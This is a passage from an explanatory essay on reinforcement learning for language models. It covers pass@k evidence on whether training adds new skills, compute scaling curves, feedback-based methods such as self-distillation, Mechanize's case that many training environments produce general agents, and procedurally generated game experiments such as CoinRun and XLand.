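A direct test of the elicitation view is to let the base model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* rollouts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate *p*,

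$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. After training, it always solves the first problem and never the second, so its pass@1 and pass@256 are both 50%. The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model almost always solved within 256 attempts.

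Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across maths, programming and visual reasoning. They compared Qwen and Llama base models with versions trained by RLVR. The trained models scored higher at small *k*, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at *k* = 128. In one run, pass@1 rose throughout training while pass@256 fell.

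A model can solve a maths problem by a lucky guess, so the team read the reasoning behind rare successes, using the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base model's broad coverage. The pattern was similar in programming, where guessing an answer that passes every test is nearly impossible.

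Later, smaller experiments had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, with an average success rate of 23.5%. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and its trained version solved 19, none of them new. The team cancelled a longer training run as a result. A difference of one problem in 30 means nothing by itself, but the trained model solved none of the ten problems the base model had missed, which is some evidence that this training method doesn't add new abilities.

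Even if the pass@k results mean that RLVR only elicits abilities the base model already has, RLVR is still useful. Users rarely have a checker that can pick one good answer out of 256, and training gets the model to give that answer on its first try. But on this view, the rollouts show which of the model's existing methods work, whereas a person learning algebra from a textbook is acquiring the methods.

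### When training adds a skill

Training elicits a skill if the base model already succeeds often enough for practical sampling to show it. It adds a skill if the trained model can solve new problems that the base model doesn't solve in any practical number of attempts. The boundary depends on how many attempts count as practical. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row probably has a pass rate below 0.3%, but not necessarily zero. A skill may also look new when the base model often gets each step right but rarely gets them all right in one attempt. For example, a model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts.

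ProRL (2025) was the first prominent claim that longer training crosses this boundary. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the ProRL team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. The model was penalised for drifting from a reference model, which the team periodically reset to keep training stable. They report that the model found solution strategies beyond its base model's abilities and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks. Critics of RLVR mostly tested shorter runs on narrower data, so their results don't refute ProRL's claim.

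*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the clearest jump, on families of problems that the base model never solved in the samples drawn. All-or-nothing rewards would have given no signal, so training first rewarded the share of test cases a solution passed, then switched to pass or fail once the model had made some progress. After long exploration, the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The base model must have had the component skills, since it could pass some tests, but it is hard to describe the result as making a familiar solution more frequent.

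For ordinary maths problems, the best evidence is *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). It followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through standard training and checked which problems the model could solve within 256 attempts. Some problems became solvable and others were lost, and the losses increasingly offset the gains as training went on. Some of these changes would happen by chance. A problem with a constant pass rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of going unsolved in one set of 256 attempts, and may then be solved in the next. But when the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, it solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did on difficult benchmarks, which chance alone wouldn't be expected to produce. Yue and colleagues may therefore have measured a net loss that hid real gains.

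*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) trained a model on 128 problems that it couldn't solve. The model started with most of a teacher's solution and had to complete only the end, then progressively more. This matched or exceeded ordinary GRPO on 2,000 problems, about 16 times as many, and pass@k on AIME improved at every *k* up to 256. But the teacher's solutions supply information that the rewards don't, so the new ability can't be attributed entirely to reinforcement learning.

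Nobody knows exactly what the base models in these studies saw in pretraining, a weakness that controlled experiments avoid. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the model's own successful rollouts. Fine-tuning improved pass@16 faster at first, particularly on easy problems, and then levelled off. Reinforcement learning kept improving and had its largest lead on the hardest problems. The paper tested the base model with up to 1,024 attempts per problem and concludes that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could solve.

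It is less settled whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine known skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned individual functions such as *f* and *g*. Through reinforcement learning, it then learned to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)), a combination it had never seen, and applied the ability in new settings. *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, found that reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems brought no improvement when supervised training had included only single parts, though it extended the skill to three, four and five linked parts when supervised training had included problems with two. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that mastered two skills separately through reinforcement learning usually failed on problems needing both, and accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy.

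Training on linked problems helps models solve longer chains of them. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked existing maths problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%.

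*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for much of the disagreement. In its controlled setting, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems lay at the edge of the model's competence. On well-covered tasks, the base model already solved nearly everything given enough attempts. This fits the results on both sides. Yue and colleagues tested maths and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while most claims of new skills come from unusual tasks or training on problems just out of reach. It may also explain the failure in *Select and Improve*, because linking three parts could be too large a first step for a model that has never linked two.

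Even when reinforcement learning adds something, the gain depends on the model's pretraining. According to *Primitives and Paths*, models that already check their work, backtrack, set subgoals and reason backwards from the goal improve more under the same training. Models that lack these habits improve much more if they are first pretrained further on text that contains them. Two base models with the same test score can therefore need very different amounts of reinforcement learning.

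### Repeating tasks until the gains run out

Developers routinely reuse tasks. Khatri and colleagues, in the study that describes ProRL, used over 400,000 GPU-hours to examine how reinforcement learning improves with compute. Their main dataset had about 53,000 maths problems. They kept 1,000 for testing and used additional compute to make more passes through the rest. The largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps. If its batch size of 2,048 refers to rollouts, as a comparison with their smaller batches suggests, the run generated about 15 million rollouts, or about 290 per problem on average.

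They fitted the pass rate on the test problems with a curve that levels off:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the compute used and *C*_mid is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain. *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. At *B* = 2, close to the value for their best method, doubling the compute from *C*_mid raises the total to 80% of the possible gain, and doubling it again raises the total to 94%. A curve fitted to the first half of the 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

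A model's performance on a fixed set of tasks can level off before the model has learned everything those tasks can teach. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues kept the same problems but used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer rollouts and larger models also raised it. They didn't vary the number of distinct problems, so we can't tell from their curves how much new tasks would add. Zeng and colleagues found that new environments improved a model that was gaining little from its original training.

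Short runs leave it uncertain whether performance has a ceiling at all. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, where each doubling of compute adds the same amount without limit. Both fitted the observed results almost perfectly and predicted performance well up to twice the compute in maths, but less reliably in coding and planning. The levelling-off usually appears only late in training, beyond what most research teams can afford.

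Repeating problems eventually stops helping and can lower final performance. Khatri and colleagues reached a higher performance ceiling by permanently dropping any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. In runs with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stalled while scores on problems from the same dataset still rose. Wang and colleagues trained on a set of 1,209 problems and saw no significant gain on their test benchmarks after step 1,000, when the model had tried each problem roughly 850 times. A developer who watches only the training reward could easily miss these stalls.

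### Learning more from each attempt

An attempt usually produces more information than a pass or fail result. For example, a crashed program returns an error message, and a tool call returns output. Several methods use this information, or a second model's judgement, to give the model feedback on which parts of an attempt to change.

In on-policy distillation, the student model generates a rollout and a stronger teacher model scores every token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A 10,000-token rollout thus provides 10,000 corrections instead of one reward. This requires running the teacher over every rollout, and the developer must have a suitable teacher. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that this is often impossible when the aim is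 to surpass existing models. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model, unlike RLVR, enabled the student to solve problems that it previously could not solve even with many attempts. That makes sense because the teacher has skills that the student lacks.

Hübotter and colleagues let the model act as its own teacher. Suppose its program crashes with a division by zero. The training program shows the model the question again together with the error message, and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token of the failed attempt. For the next token *y*, after the tokens already written, the advantage is

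$$A(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,f)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

where *x* is the question, *f* is the feedback and π is the model's probability. If a token's probability drops from 60% to 6% once the model has seen the error, its advantage is −2.3. If the probability hardly changes, the advantage is close to zero. The model can therefore correct the faulty line and leave the rest of the program nearly untouched, whereas GRPO would penalise every token equally.

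On competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the rollouts, and eventually reached 48.8%, compared with GRPO's 41.2%. The method needs no extra rollouts, but the model must process each attempt again with the feedback in its context, which added little time per step. The benefit grew with model size, presumably because larger models are better at identifying what went wrong.

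*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes another version, in which the model revises its answer after receiving written feedback. Training then makes the model more likely to give the revised answer first, so that it eventually needs no feedback. This turns corrected failures into examples of success, but the model must generate a second answer for each attempt, and someone or something must write the feedback.

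Step-level rewards score intermediate steps instead of only the final result, but these scores are hard to obtain. People can label steps, a second model can judge them, or the model can continue from each step several times to see how often it succeeds. With 20 steps and eight continuations from each, the last method needs 160 partial rollouts to score one attempt, which could easily cancel any saving. Partial credit is easier to obtain when a task naturally provides it. The test-by-test rewards in *RL Grokking Recipe* require almost no extra computation, since the checker runs the tests anyway, and they made learning possible where pass/fail rewards gave no signal. *Composition-RL* suggests that linked problems work similarly, because a correct final answer means the first half was probably correct too.

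A model can also learn from what its environment returns. Ordinary RLVR adjusts only the probabilities of the model's own tokens, not those of the text that tools produce. Prime Intellect's *True Agents Model the World* (2026) gives tool outputs a small constant positive advantage, so that the model also learns to predict them, such as the result or error message from a program it runs. This is similar to how game-playing agents learn a world model. It adds no significant computation, because the model already processes those tokens during training.

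Prime Intellect tested the method on Forth, a programming language that models don't know well. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to solve the training problems no faster than with plain reinforcement learning, but it did better on harder problems kept out of training. A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, also did better on the held-out problems for most of its run, with slightly fewer turns per attempt. The results depended heavily on the weight given to prediction. With a weight of 0.05, the larger model began to deteriorate on Forth after about 50 steps. With 0.005, it improved for about 500 steps, nearly ten passes through 419 problems, before its test scores suddenly dropped. When the tool outputs were web pages, which a model can memorise, test scores collapsed after roughly one pass. Prime Intellect gives no overall figure for rollouts saved, and with so few runs some of the differences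 could be noise.

### What the savings imply about the cause

In Hübotter and colleagues' most informative experiment, the environment returned only pass or fail. They showed the model one of its own successful attempts at a question and let it reassess its failed attempts at the same question. Accuracy on science questions and tool use averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. On chemistry, an Olmo model trained this way reached 68.0% after one hour, while the best GRPO version reached 57.5% after five. But GRPO finished ahead on biology with both models. The new method also produced much shorter answers, so the hours saved don't imply a proportional reduction in rollouts.

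Both methods received the same rewards, so the difference in learning speed can't come from the number of bits in a reward. It suggests that GRPO wastes some of the information it already has by spreading credit evenly over a rollout. The new method plausibly learned faster because it assigned credit better, which requires a model that can recognise its own mistakes.

Error messages reduced the number of rollouts only fourfold, even though a long written comment could carry thousands of times as much information as a pass/fail result. Much of an error message is irrelevant or predictable, and the model still has to find a working solution after it learns why an attempt failed. A fourfold saving would reduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts to about 1.3 million, which is still far more attempts than any student makes.

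## The argument that many environments will produce general agency

Better feedback helps a model learn more from each attempt. A more ambitious proposal is to train the model in so many different environments that it can handle a new one with little or no practice there.

### The proposal and its models

In June 2025, Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, predicted that reinforcement learning across thousands of diverse environments would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. They compare this change to the arrival of GPT-3 in 2020. Before GPT-3, developers got the best results by pretraining a model on general text and fine-tuning it separately for each task. GPT-3 often beat these specialised models after seeing only a few examples in its prompt. Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning is still at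 the stage before GPT-3, because developers train models on narrow tasks and the resulting skills break down on other tasks.

Amodei made a similar comparison in February 2026, using an earlier pair of models. He told Patel that GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of mostly literary text, and that improvement on such text didn't carry over well to other kinds. GPT-2, which learned from web pages linked on Reddit, began to generalise. It could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, which amounts to a crude linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now going through the same change as developers move from competition maths to code and then to many other tasks, so he sees environments as a route to general ability.

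Mechanize and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the idea. When Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize, they said it would produce data, evaluations and simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning, and they described the $18 trillion that American workers earn each year as its potential market. Anthropic sells the models that such training is supposed to improve.

The comparison with pretraining works only if three things are true:

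- Pretraining generalised because the text was broad, as well as because there was so much of it.
- Environments have something in common that a model can carry from one to the next, such as planning, checking results and recovering from errors.
- Rewards can teach a model these common skills.

### Whether breadth made pretraining general

The history of GPT models doesn't separate the effect of broader training data from the effect of more data. GPT-2 trained on broader data than GPT-1, but its largest model also had about 13 times as many parameters and trained on several times as much text. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is even weaker evidence for breadth. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters and again trained mostly on web text, so its success is better evidence for scale. Amodei's comparison suits the argument better than Mechanize's because he lists the quantity of data and the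 breadth of its distribution as separate ingredients of progress, though he doesn't measure how much each contributed.

There is better evidence that volume alone isn't enough. By common estimates, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used about as much compute as GPT-3, and it could only play Go. But it started from random weights and never saw any text, so we can't infer from it what a pretrained model would gain from a thousand environments instead of one. A clean test of the pretraining claim would hold the model and the number of tokens fixed and vary only the number of sources.

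Amodei also reports that performance on a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks rises steadily with the logarithm of training, as it did in pretraining. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) objects that no well-fitted public trend supports such confidence. That objection was slightly too strong, since Khatri and colleagues had already published a curve that predicted the later part of a long maths run. But their curve levels off, and they fitted it to problems from the same dataset as the training problems. Steady progress on the kinds of task a model practises doesn't show that it will do well on other kinds.

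### What environments have in common

All pretraining text poses the same prediction task, and most of it is written in a few languages and describes the same world. Environments differ much more in what the model can do and in what counts as success, so whatever they share has to be more abstract. Barnett and colleagues suggest that the shared skills are following detailed instructions, noticing earlier mistakes, working steadily for a long time and not settling for a solution that merely looks good enough.

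Some of these habits do appear without anyone teaching them directly. In *DeepSeek-R1*, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during training, though the model's answers also grew longer, which may explain part of the rise. According to Barber and Denain, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also sees models develop strategies that look like reasoning when they train on a wide range of checkable tasks.

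The same DeepSeek model shows that such habits may not transfer to every kind of task. It was trained on checkable reasoning tasks and did well on competition problems and graduate-level science questions, but its performance in writing and open-ended question answering was limited. Supporters of broad training can reply that its training was still too narrow.

A habit such as checking one's work can also require different behaviour in different environments. A model can check a program by running the tests, but it has to check the amount of a payment before sending it, because it can't take the money back. A model that has practised only in environments that can be reset may learn to try things and see what happens, which works for debugging code but could lead it to pay suppliers the wrong amount. More environments would help here only if some of them penalised irreversible mistakes.

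### Whether rewards can teach it

Training on varied environments could favour general habits over tricks. If a model can pass each environment either by checking its work or by a trick that works only there, training reinforces checking far more often, because checking earns rewards everywhere. This is the most convincing mechanism behind the proposal. However, a large model could also learn to recognise each environment and use the matching trick. Schulman's count suggests that a model has ample capacity for this, since even a small adapter could store everything learned from the rewards in his experiments.

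Rewards can teach some things that demonstrations leave out. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that human-written solutions often omit the steps where the writer reflects and checks. A model that tries its own approaches can discover that these steps help. But the base model had already learned many approaches from its pretraining text, which included some web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. The web has many worked maths problems but far fewer complete records of someone spending three weeks sorting out a company's accounts, so reinforcement learning would have less to select from on long office tasks.

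The approach also needs a reliable checker. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because their correctness is hard to determine. For general questions, a second model had to judge helpfulness, and its rewards sometimes kept rising while programming performance fell. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of its final stage. Amodei told Patel that his main remaining uncertainty is about tasks without a clear check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He said Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from checkable tasks to these, but gave no figures.

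### Mechanize's arithmetic

Barnett and colleagues estimate the amount of training by scaling up DeepSeek-R1. They count its training as 600,000 maths problems, or about six years of continuous human work, and put the compute at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP for each year of tasks. A run with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which they consider comparable to a frontier model's pretraining, would then need

$$\frac{6\times10^{26}}{10^{23}} = 6{,}000 \text{ years of tasks}$$

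They treat 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude and compare it with the human effort behind Windows Server 2008 or *Grand Theft Auto V*. But 10,000 years of continuous work is about 44,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. If the software estimates count working years, as they usually would, the training tasks would take as much work as about four such projects.

Both starting figures appear to be wrong. The number of problems should be about 80,000 or 208,000, depending on which of DeepSeek's counts is right.

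The compute figure comes from an estimate by Ege Erdil, one of Mechanize's founders. The research institute Epoch AI, which published it, describes it as uncertain and says it assumes about 2 trillion generated tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could have generated at most 0.21 trillion, even if all 5.3 million of its rollouts had run to the maximum length. At Erdil's rate of compute per token, that is at most about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of his figure. Including DeepSeek-R1's own training wouldn't close the gap, because it used less than half as many GPU hours as R1-Zero's.

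| Problems in the original run | Years of tasks in that run | Years needed for 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if the run used 6 × 10²³ | Years needed, if it used 6 × 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 5.7 | 5,700 | 57,000 |
| 208,000 | 2.0 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 80,000 | 0.76 | 760 | 7,600 |

Correcting both errors gives roughly 8,000 to 20,000 years or more. Mechanize's figure of 10,000 is therefore still the right order of magnitude, partly by luck, since the errors push the estimate in opposite directions. The estimate also assumes that future runs will make as many attempts at each task as DeepSeek did, which Barnett and colleagues acknowledge is uncertain. With 64 attempts per task instead of 16, the same compute would cover a quarter as many tasks.

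A more serious limitation is that the calculation measures only volume. It gives the number of task-years that would occupy a certain amount of compute, and the result would be the same if every task came from one program that generates sorting problems. Barnett and colleagues expect to need thousands of environments, but they don't derive that estimate.

Using more compute with current training methods may not bring the change Barnett and colleagues predict. In his December 2025 essay, Patel cites Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more compute to produce a gain like that from one GPT generation to the next. Barnett and colleagues propose about a thousand times more by their own figures, or ten thousand by the corrected ones. Ord inferred his estimate from the results of OpenAI's o-series models, so it may not apply to much more varied training.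 But if he is roughly right about current methods, most of the improvement would have to come from the variety of environments.

### Replication training

Barnett and colleagues propose to get the many tasks this requires from existing software, by a method they call replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of a program and has to write a program that behaves exactly like the original. The checker can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. They would start with command-line tools for obscure hashing and encryption algorithms, then move on to websites, professional software and games.

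The method has three advantages. Software is plentiful, the original program provides the right answers, and a large program requires sustained, careful work. A tool with 10,000 lines of code gives a model many chances to make a mistake early and find it later.

Barnett and colleagues concede that good tests still take a lot of engineering, and that exact copying is an unusual job for a programmer, though it does come up when a company moves an old system to a new language. They also doubt that replication training would lead to automating all work. A model could become excellent at programming to a precise specification without learning to manage people or make plans outside software. They see replication training as a step toward some later method.

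Hashing tools could also be difficult to grade, because one small error usually changes the whole output, so an almost correct program fails as completely as a hopeless one. Unless the tests also cover the program's parts, the model may get no successes to learn from. Well-known open-source tools may instead be too easy, because the model may remember their code from pretraining.

Replication training also provides less breadth than the range of programs suggests. A chess game and a tax calculator are different programs, but to replicate either one, the model reads a specification, edits files and runs tests. Under Zhang and colleagues' stricter definition, these could be two tasks in one environment. Because the model is given a specification, it also doesn't have to find out what somebody wants, which is a large part of many jobs.

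### The cost of variety

Pretraining used text that people had already written for their own reasons, but most environments have to be built. Barnett and colleagues reply that compute dominates the cost of training, so a developer could scale up reinforcement learning without spending much more overall.

Current prices make this doubtful. If each task would take a person eight hours, 10,000 years of tasks is about 11 million tasks. Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees reported prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, so these would cost $2.2 billion to $22 billion. DeepSeek puts the compute for R1-Zero at about $202,000, so ten thousand times as much compute would cost about $2 billion. Developers can reuse tasks in later runs, which spreads the cost. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which would buy between half a million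 and 5 million tasks at the same prices.

Automation may reduce the price of environments. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observe in *Echoverse* that recent systems generate environments in bulk for agents that operate computers. They think the number of environments is no longer the bottleneck and that more depends on what each one contains, including how much of an application's behaviour it reproduces and whether it makes the agent practise the interactions it fails at. If they are right, a developer could gain less from 10,000 shallow environments than from 100 good ones.

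### Whether a general learner would need the practice

People don't rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel uses this to object that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and custom environments to learn Excel or a web browser. He associates the objection with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, but said he didn't know whether Sutton would put it this way. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Amodei says his own view of scaling is basically the same. A critic could answer that thousands of hand-built environments are human knowledge in another form.

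Patel's December essay presents the objection as a dilemma: if models will soon learn on the job, training them on particular programs in advance is pointless, and if they won't, general human-like AI isn't close. Mechanize and Amodei have a third possibility in mind, which is that practice in many environments could teach a model to learn on the job. The Excel training would then be useful even if the model never opened Excel again.

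Another reply is that teaching a skill once in training is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but not for the many small skills that belong to one workplace. A biologist told him that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argues that nobody wants to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when a person can learn such things from a colleague's explanation.

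Broad training would answer Patel if it enabled a model to learn the macrophage task from a short explanation and a few slides, but not if it only added laboratory work to the subjects a developer had covered. Developers' purchases can't show which will happen, because a company would buy spreadsheet environments whether it wanted better spreadsheet work, better learning in general or both.

### Coverage that looks like generality

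A model can seem general because its training included something close to almost every question people ask. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher quoted in *The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel, 2026), suspects something like this about recent progress. Developers have paid doctors, scientists and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and model answers for the abilities that benchmarks test. Millidge compares the result to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote down experts' rules by hand, and concludes that models still lack the "critical core of learning". Patel similarly suggests that developers have mainly widened and improved the training data, and have made little progress in how efficiently models learn from it.

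The same doubt applies to pretraining. Amodei's model had never seen that list of houses, but it had probably seen many tables in which one number rose with another. Completing the list takes some generalisation, though perhaps only to a case similar to those in the training data.

If pretraining works mainly through coverage, comparing it with training on environments gives the argument much less support. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 300 million documents if each had 1,000 tokens. A few thousand environments are far fewer, even if each generates many tasks, and most new jobs would not closely resemble any of them. Defenders of the argument can reply that this coverage may be enough in practice, since much office work uses the same few dozen programs. Environments would then be valuable, but developers would have to keep building them as the work changed.

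If a model relies on coverage, it should perform worse the less a new environment resembles anything in training. If it has learned general habits, this drop should be much smaller, provided the new environment is no harder in other ways.

### Two meanings of "substitute for data"

People who say that diverse environments can replace data may mean that a model trained in them will do better on its first attempts in an unseen environment, or that it will need fewer tasks there to learn a new skill.

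Suppose a developer has 10,000 training tasks, divided among *N* environments with *M* tasks each. A narrow run uses *N* = 10 and *M* = 1,000, and a broad run uses *N* = 1,000 and *M* = 10. Both models then train in a held-out environment, such as an unfamiliar booking system, until they pass 80% of new tasks there. The figures below are invented and, for simplicity, based on a pass rate that rises linearly.

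| Training | Pass rate before practice | Gain per 100 practice tasks | Practice tasks to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20% | 12 points | 500 |
| Broad, with better first attempts | 40% | 12 points | 333 |
| Broad, with faster learning | 20% | 60 points | 100 |

Here the model needs 167 fewer practice tasks because its first attempts are better, even though it learns no faster. A lower task count therefore doesn't prove that a model has become a better learner.

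To measure performance on first attempts, researchers would train models on the same number of tasks and rollouts, vary only *N*, and test them in held-out environments without further training. To measure learning speed, they would continue training each model there and plot its pass rate against the number of practice tasks. They should compare models from the same starting pass rate, because a higher one can speed up reinforcement learning by producing more groups with both successes and failures.

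A model can also learn in context. To test this, researchers would keep the weights fixed, give the model its notes and results from earlier tasks, and measure how quickly later attempts improve. This is the closest test of the rapid adaptation that Mechanize predicts, and of Patel's macrophage example.

Whether extra environments are worth their cost depends on how many new skills a developer wants the model to learn. Suppose setting up an environment costs as much as writing 20 tasks. The broad run's 990 extra environments then cost as much as writing 19,800 tasks. If they speed up learning, as in the last row of the table, they save 400 practice tasks per new skill, and the developer recovers the cost after about 50 skills. If they only improve first attempts, as in the second-to-last row, recovering the cost takes about 119 skills.

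## Experiments that vary the number of training environments

Early experiments on whether variety helps used video games, because a program can generate as many levels as researchers need.

### How many levels a game-playing agent needs

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character must reach a coin at the far right of the level without hitting an obstacle. The coin is the only reward. A number called a seed determines each level's layout, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on a new level every time. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and was then tested on unseen levels without further training.

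| Training levels | Training levels solved, deeper network | Unseen levels solved, deeper network | Unseen levels solved, three-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 66.8% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 72.5% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 78.4% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 87.6% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 90.0% |

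In CoinRun, the agent that practised on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but only two-thirds of the unseen ones, so it had partly memorised its training levels. The agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million. If the 100-level agent played about as many games, it attempted each level some 20,000 times. Spreading the same amount of practice over 4,000 levels raised success on unseen levels to 96%.

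The number of levels needed also depends on the network. The deeper network solved 85% of unseen levels after training on 1,000, while the three-layer network needed 8,000 to reach 84%. Cobbe and colleagues also found that an agent trained on only 500 levels did better on new ones when they sometimes replaced its chosen action with a random one during training. The random moves may have added useful variety within the same levels by putting the agent in positions it wouldn't otherwise have reached.

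Two harder games required many more levels. In one, the agent had to find its way through a maze while seeing only the nearest cells. It solved 68% of unseen mazes after training on 1,000, 87% after 16,000 and 99% after 128,000. In the other, it had to explore a large level and collect scattered coins while avoiding monsters. With 100 training levels it scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones, but with about 400,000 it scored 15.2 on both. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the score on training levels rose because a large collection includes levels of varying difficulty, which lead the agent towards skills that work on all of them.

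*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by members of the same team, extended the test to 16 games with a benchmark called Procgen. According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), agents trained with proximal policy optimisation did significantly worse on unseen levels than on their training levels in all 16. But the standard test trains a separate agent for each game, so it measures transfer between levels of the same game, not between games. CoinRun's levels also all follow the same rules, so they count as many tasks in a single environment under the stricter definition, which requires different rules.

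### A world in which the rules change

DeepMind's XLand varied the game as well as the layout. Each task in this simulated 3D world combines a game, a landscape and sometimes other players (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). In 2023, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a purple cube may replace a yellow sphere and a black cube when they come near each other. A task can hide some of its rules, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. These combinations allow more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. Because its rules vary, XLand contains many environments even under the stricter definition.

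*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent trained to learn a new task while playing it. In training, AdA got between one and six trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world returned to its starting state after each trial, but AdA kept its memory of earlier ones. An agent that experiments in the first trial and remembers what worked can earn more reward in later trials, so training reinforces this behaviour. Researchers call this kind of training meta-reinforcement learning. AdA's weights stay fixed during testing, so it learns new tasks only through its memory, much as a language model learns in context.

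This design tests both meanings of "substitute for data". The first trial shows how well AdA does before any practice on the task, and later trials show how fast it learns. Additional trials improved its score on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. Its first-trial scores were as good as those of an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt didn't make its first attempts worse.

The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks that it had kept out of AdA's training. Both improved over repeated trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as people did, especially over the first few trials. The human players had received training, but they reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one where the player has to use one object as a tool to move another, a situation that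 almost never arises in XLand. AdA solved others that people couldn't, probably because the character was difficult to control in them.

AdA could learn within minutes because it had already practised for 100 billion steps in its main training run. It observes the world 7.5 times a second, so this is about 420 years of play if a step is one observation, or about 105 years if a step is one frame of the simulation. The result shows that training across many environments can produce fast learning in similar ones, but the initial training was longer than a typical human life.

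A comparison of two task collections is more informative about variety. One contained 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 landscapes and 50,000 games, and the other contained 25 billion, made from 50,000 landscapes and 500,000 games. Agents of the same size did better on held-out tasks after training on the larger collection, particularly on the tasks where scores were lowest. The larger of two agents benefited more. At roughly 650 steps per episode, 100 billion steps of training would allow about 150 million episodes, which is too few to try every task in even the smaller collection. If the comparison used a similar amount of training, agents could rarely have repeated a task by chance, so the benefit came mostly from encountering more landscapes and games.

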